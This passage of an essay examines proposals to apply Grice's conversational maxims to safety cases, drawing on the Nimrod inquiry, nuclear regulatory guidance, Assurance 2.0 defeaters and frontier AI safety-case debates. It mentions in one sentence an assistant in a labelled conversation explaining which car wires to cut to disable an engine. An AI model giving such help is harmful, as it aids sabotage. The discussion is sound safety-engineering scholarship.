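But in this reply, the developer and regulator share the aim of finding out what the evidence shows. A good exchange would then leave the regulator as confident as the evidence warrants, and the regulator might refuse approval. This aim is the same as persuading the regulator only if the system is safe and the evidence is good enough, and the regulator's job is to check both.

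Benton argues in *Gricean Quality* that quality, unlike the other maxims, does not depend on the Cooperative Principle. If that is right, the developer would have to be honest even without a shared aim, and shouldn't assert anything without adequate evidence even if it regards the regulator as an opponent.

### True statements that mislead

Grice pointed out that what a speaker says may be true while what the speaker implicates is false. Suppose a developer truthfully tells a clinician that the prototype scored 0.94 on 231 admissions held out from its training. The clinician, assuming that the developer would mention anything important, may infer that these were typical intensive-care patients. But Jia and colleagues had left out patients who died in hospital and those whose extubation failed.

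Kaas and Habli could reply that this already violates the maxims, because the developer has given less information than the clinician needs. They would be right, but whoever grades the conversation has to know what the developer left out, and can't learn that from a transcript. Their repeated warnings about saying too much also make omissions easier to excuse. Grice doubted that the maxim against giving too much information was needed, since extra information might only waste time, and the maxim of relevance might cover the cases that matter.

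The developer can prevent the false inference by adding that the test left these patients out. Miehling and colleagues would make this kind of disclosure a rule, as part of two more maxims they propose for conversations between people and AI systems. Under the maxim of benevolence, speakers must not give harmful or insensitive replies or go along with harmful requests. Transparency requires them to be open about the limits of their knowledge, what they can do, and what they won't discuss.

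Kaas and Habli's dialogues are between people, so the proposal doesn't apply to them directly. The maxims of quantity and quality also arguably cover most of what transparency requires. A separate transparency rule would still be useful because people trying to persuade someone have a motive to leave out the limits of what they know.

Miehling and colleagues also found that grading conversations by maxims can produce mistakes. They had three language models label 1,000 conversations, and compared the labels for 50 of them with human labels. In one conversation, a user asked which wires to cut to interfere with a car's engine, and an assistant explained. One of the models marked the answer as off topic because it was harmful, though it answered the question directly. Newer models may do better, but people could make the same kind of mistake. For instance, a regulator who distrusts a developer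 might mark a relevant answer as irrelevant.

### "We know it is safe, but it might not be"

If safety claims are fallible knowledge, a developer should be able to say truthfully, "We know it is safe, but it might not be." Most people would hear this as a contradiction. Philosophers who accept fallible knowledge have tried to explain this with Grice's theory, arguing that both halves can be true and clash only in what they implicate. Vollet (2023), in *Fallibilism and the Certainty Norm of Assertion*, examines three versions of this explanation and rejects them all.

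The philosopher Patrick Rysiew suggested that "we know" conveys enough confidence to dismiss any doubts under discussion, while "it might not be" raises a doubt that the speaker can't dismiss. Vollet objects that Grice's maxims don't predict this. By the maxim of quantity, "we know" should suggest something short of certainty, because a speaker who was certain could have said so.

Rysiew and Trent Dougherty later argued that "it might not be safe" is a weak claim to make if you know that it is safe, so a listener infers that you don't know. But the developer has just claimed to know, which ought to block the inference. Vollet compares this to "John and Mary married and had children, but they had their children first", where the first half suggests that the marriage came first and the second half corrects this without sounding contradictory.

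Dougherty and Rysiew also proposed that because almost everything we know could conceivably be wrong, mentioning the possibility implies that it is serious. Vollet replies that a possibility can be serious enough to act on without being serious enough to rule out knowledge. Dougherty and Rysiew's proposal also fails to explain why "It is safe, but it might not be" sounds just as bad, even though the speaker hasn't mentioned knowledge.

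Vollet's own explanation is that people should assert only what is certain by the standards of the conversation. On this view, someone who says "We know it is safe" presents the system's safety as certain, then takes that back by adding "it might not be." Knowledge can still fall short of certainty. For example, someone may know that the bank will be open and still check, because there is a small chance it won't be.

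Benton reads Grice's maxim of quality as a requirement of knowledge. Taken literally, the maxim would allow people to assert something they have evidence for but don't believe. Benton thinks this is too weak, and points out that we treat "Is it safe?" and "Do you know whether it is safe?" as nearly the same question. "Do you have good reason to think it is safe?" is a different and easier one. This reading suits Kaas and Habli, because a developer who has fallible knowledge that the system is safe may say so. On Vollet's view that may not be enough, since a regulator could require more certainty than the developer's knowledge provides.

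Kaas and Habli can give useful advice without settling this dispute, but they need a better sentence than "We know it is safe, but it might not be." Insisting that the system is certainly safe could backfire because, as Grice noticed, a speaker who volunteers that something is certain can make the listener wonder whether it is. The developer could instead tell the clinician that the tests support using the system in this unit with trained staff, but that nobody has tested it on patients whose extubation had failed before. The clinician would then know which patients to be careful with.

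## What the proposal adds to safety-case practice

Engineers disagree about what a safety case is for. Kaas and Habli take two purposes from Patrick Graydon's survey of the schools of thought: (1) to tell different audiences the story of a system's safety, including what safety means for that system and how the system achieves it, and (2) to establish confidence in the safety claim. These purposes can conflict, because an engineer who documents every requirement at every level of the design may include so much technical detail that the story is hard to follow.

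The maxims suit the storytelling well, since a story can be too long, irrelevant or obscure for its audience. They help less with confidence, because the maxim of quality gives developers no guidance on where to look for evidence or how much weight to give a test result.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. Fuel, most likely from an overflow during air-to-air refuelling, had reached a hot pipe. The design flaws behind this went back as far as 1969.

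The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence drew up its safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. In the executive summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and the fatal hazard was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The project team failed to read the reports carefully and QinetiQ hadn't read any of them, but both signed off the work. The project team later classed the fatal hazard as tolerable.

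BAE Systems clearly broke the maxim of quantity at those meetings. Grice's theory also helps explain why its silence was so effective. People at a handover expect to hear about unfinished work, so if nobody mentions any, they infer there is none.

But the maxims are rules for speakers, and much of the failure was the listeners'. Kaas and Habli's advice to keep answers short depends on a listener who asks for more when necessary. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ failed to ask any intelligent questions at the key meetings. When listeners don't ask such questions, a speaker can give a short answer that leaves out whatever they would rather not discuss.

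Sincerity did not prevent mistakes either. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Someone who believed this could call a risk tolerable, check the claim against the maxim of quality, and think it passed.

The faults in the Nimrod safety case were not unusual. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed a dozen shortcomings of military safety cases in general. The table matches some of these, along with the Nimrod faults, to the maxims.

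| Fault | Maxim broken | What a reviewer needs to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive length and repetition | Quantity, manner | The document |
| Obscure language | Manner | The document |
| Equal attention to trivial and catastrophic hazards | Relation | Knowledge of which hazards are serious |
| Silence about open hazards at the handover | Quantity | The list of hazards |
| "Tolerable" as the label for the fatal hazard | Quality | An engineering assessment of the fire risk |
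| An argument based on the original design of an ageing aircraft | Quality | Knowledge of the aircraft's present condition |
| No contribution from crews or maintenance staff | None | Knowledge of who took part |
| Audits of the process but not the substance | None | Knowledge of what the auditors checked |

A reviewer with only the document and the maxims could find the first two faults. These faults didn't cause the fire, but they waste readers' time and can hide something worse.

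### Advice that engineers already had

Haddon-Cave recommended that safety cases be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". Much of this overlaps with Grice's maxims of quantity and manner. Accessibility is partly practical, because Haddon-Cave found safety cases in databases that front-line staff couldn't easily reach, and better wording wouldn't have helped them.

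"Home-grown" means that the organisation responsible for the aircraft should write the safety case itself, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain it. Grice has no counterpart to this requirement, so a conversation can follow every maxim and still leave out the person who knows about the aircraft's leaks. At the Nimrod's home base, very few people knew that the safety case existed.

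Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that their writers would stop assuming safety. He shared the view of two York engineers, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe". For Kaas and Habli, who define safety in terms of acceptable risk, the two claims may mean much the same thing, but their implicatures differ. "The system is safe" suggests that nothing is left to do, while "the risks are controlled" prompts a listener to ask which risks and how.

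The ministry accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, as Haddon-Cave noted in a statement, *Nimrod Review* (2009). The new name didn't last. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry was among the authorities that reviewed and rejected risk cases. *MASSC Issue 3*, the Military Aviation Authority's manual on safety cases for military aircraft, kept the old name but included a chapter on common pitfalls, with the Nimrod as an example.

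Other regulators have also reached similar conclusions without drawing on Grice. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, tells its inspectors to look for eight qualities in a safety case. One is intelligibility, which means that writers should organise the case around the needs of operators, maintenance staff and managers, and use terms they readily understand. This is close to what Kaas and Habli mean by relevance. Another quality is balance, which means that writers should identify areas of uncertainty and explain potential weaknesses openly, for example in the summary or main conclusions.

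ONR's advice on balance is more useful than the maxim of quantity because it is more definite. The ventilator system's developers could read the maxim and decide that a clinician didn't need to know that their test had left out patients whose extubation had failed. Under ONR's guidance, they would have to state the omission where a busy reader would see it.

The maxims therefore add little to a document that already meets good regulatory guidance. They are more useful where there is no document, such as at a patient's bedside, or where people rely on a meeting instead of reading the document, as they did with the Nimrod.

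### Finding doubts and weighing them

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) list three main ways AI assurance could fail. It could address the wrong risks, use inadequate techniques for the risks it does address, or fail to communicate its claims to the public and others. The maxims bear directly only on communication. Bloomfield and Rushby's own method, Assurance 2.0, is mostly a way to improve the argument itself.

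Assurance 2.0 relies heavily on defeaters, which are doubts that could undermine a claim or its support. Kaas and Habli mention defeaters too, but give no procedure for finding or answering them. In Assurance 2.0, a reviewer can attach a defeater to any part of the argument. The developers must then refute it with a further argument or openly accept it as a remaining risk, and the case isn't finished until they have dealt with every defeater. Under that rule, nobody could have presented the Nimrod safety case as complete while 40 per cent of its hazards were still open.

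Bloomfield and Rushby also set a higher standard for the reasoning. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes safety arguments as mostly inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the conclusion probable but can't prove it. In Assurance 2.0, the claims at each step should normally entail the claim above them, and engineers have to state any extra condition this depends on. The conclusion should also be indefeasible, meaning that reviewers can't conceive of any new information that would change their judgement.

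Assurance 2.0 moves doubt out of the reasoning and into stated premises that a reviewer can challenge directly, such as the premise that future patients will resemble the test patients. This doesn't require the infallible knowledge that Kaas and Habli say is impossible. Reviewers can still fail to conceive of something that later happens, and the underlying evidence can still be misleading.

Bloomfield and Rushby weigh evidence by how much it adds to an earlier belief, and they check whether it would support the opposite claim just as well. This exposes the weak answer in Kaas and Habli's third dialogue, where the developer says that ethnicity has almost no importance in the network's predictions. Suppose a regulator starts out evenly divided on whether the system is biased. With invented figures, the chance of finding near-zero importance might be 90 per cent if the system is unbiased and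 80 per cent if it is biased, because other inputs can carry the same information. The regulator's new estimate should then be:

P(unbiased | near-zero importance) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

The developer's answer has raised the regulator's confidence that the system is unbiased from 50 to 53 per cent. A direct comparison of error rates between ethnic groups would provide much stronger evidence. If the chance of finding equal error rates were 90 per cent for an unbiased system and 10 per cent for a biased one, finding them would raise the regulator's confidence from 50 to 90 per cent. The maxim of quality requires "adequate" evidence, and a calculation like this helps show what "adequate" means.

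Engineers can also estimate their confidence in the whole argument. One cautious method that Bloomfield and Rushby mention is to assume roughly the worst about how doubts combine. If a conclusion follows from five claims and the reviewers are 95 per cent confident in each, the worst case is that the doubts never overlap:

confidence in the conclusion ≥ 1 − (5 × 0.05) = 0.75

Five claims that each look solid can leave a one in four chance that at least one is false. This calculation works only if the claims entail the conclusion, which is one reason to insist on strict reasoning. The result is also only as good as the five probability estimates, which are usually somebody's judgement.

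Defeaters and percentages don't show a developer how to explain any of this. A clinician who hears "75 per cent confidence" might easily think that the system is safe for three patients in four. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that full cases are often too large for users, so they expect evaluators to write a short "sentencing statement" explaining why the system is safe, why anyone should believe it, and where and how to use it. They say much less about how to write one for a particular reader, and the maxims would be useful for that once somebody else has done the engineering.

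Kaas and Habli discuss fallacies only in a footnote, where they say that researchers have already documented some in safety cases. A list of fallacies gives a reviewer errors to look for in the reasoning itself. For example, the argument "The system is safe because it passed our safety review, and the review is sound because it approves only safe systems" is circular, even though it is brief, relevant and easy to follow, and its author may sincerely believe it.

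### Safety cases for frontier AI

Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases for frontier AI start too late. One of their examples is an influential framework by Clymer and colleagues, which deliberately concentrates on deployment decisions, although Clymer's team says that developers could adapt it to decisions about further training. Others have proposed a separate safety case for the first stage of training, but Feakins and colleagues object that this splits up decisions that affect one another. They also criticise a published example that supports the claim "this AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack" with evidence but no argument connecting the two.

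A developer could present a safety case late and still follow every Gricean maxim. "Our tests found no dangerous behaviour" may be true, relevant, brief and clear, but a regulator would probably learn more by asking what the developer changed during training because of a hazard it had found. Kaas and Habli want communication about safety to continue throughout design, development and deployment. If developers did this, regulators could ask such questions while there was still time to change the model.

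Feakins and colleagues report a more basic worry from Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI alignment. He thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. They reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development, so his criticism applies to the way AI companies have used the idea. They see his criticism as a version of safety engineers' old complaint about "paper safety".

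Their reply answers only part of the worry. An engineer who finds a hazard early can still change the design, and a company that hasn't yet spent its training budget has less reason to explain the hazard away. But a person whose job is to argue that a system is safe will still be tempted to look for favourable evidence. BAE Systems and the ministry worked on the Nimrod case for about four years, and the belief that the aircraft was safe anyway persisted throughout. Defeaters and hostile reviewers are a better remedy than an earlier start, though the two can be combined.

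### Simplifications that are "true enough"

Safety engineers often say things they know to be false, such as that two components are independent when they share a power supply, or that staff always follow procedure. A strict reading of Grice's maxim of quality would forbid such statements.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, include such simplifications in the safety case. They use the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehood" for a deliberately inaccurate description that helps people understand something they would otherwise miss. The developers must identify each one and show that it is true enough for the decision being made.

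Suppose the ventilator system's developers assume that clinicians always test a patient's breathing before removing the tube. This is probably true enough for estimating how many breathing tests the hospital will need, but not how many patients will come to harm, because the patients most at risk are those whose exhausted clinician skips the test.

Grice's maxim doesn't rule out the assumption if the developers are open about it. The statement "our estimate assumes that clinicians always test first" is true even though clinicians don't always test first. Judging whether the assumption is harmless still takes knowledge of hospitals. In one of the safety-case traps that Tim Kelly described, developers use a diagram to claim that they have acceptably mitigated all identified hazards, when the hazard log shows that the situation is more complicated. That simplification fails because it hides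 information the reader needs.

Barrett and colleagues also warn that a safety case can be too coherent. Its writers may have left out awkward facts or narrowed the definition of the system until the argument worked. AI makes this harder to spot. In the past, a good safety case was decent evidence that its writers understood the system. A language model can now produce an orderly and relevant document without anyone understanding the system, so a document that satisfies the maxim of manner is weaker evidence of understanding than it used to be.

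Their remedy is to examine the person making the decision. That person claims in writing to understand enough to decide, and supports the claim by explaining the argument, predicting how it would change in new circumstances, and challenging it. The person also lists what they don't understand and notes whether the decision depends on it. QinetiQ's representatives could not honestly have written such a statement. Barrett and colleagues have tried the method on a fictional robotics company and on the argument of a book about AI and extinction, but they haven't yet tested real decision-makers.

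### How to test the maxims

A fair test of the maxims would use real safety cases instead of invented dialogues and would separate the two purposes Kaas and Habli took from Graydon.

To test whether the maxims help reviewers judge how much confidence a safety case deserves, researchers could give reviewers several safety cases with known faults, some in the writing and some in the engineering. They could randomly assign each reviewer to apply the maxims, apply ONR's eight qualities or search for defeaters, then compare how many real faults each group found, how many false alarms it raised and how long it took. Judging by the Nimrod safety case, reviewers using the maxims would be good at spotting obscure writing but bad at noticing missing hazards.

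To test whether the maxims improve communication, developers with and without training in them could explain systems to clinicians. The researchers would then ask the clinicians how often they expected each system to be wrong and when they would refuse to rely on it, and compare the answers with the system's actual performance. Half of the systems should be unsafe. If clinicians who heard from trained developers were more willing to trust both the safe and unsafe systems, the training would have made developers more persuasive without helping clinicians judge the systems.
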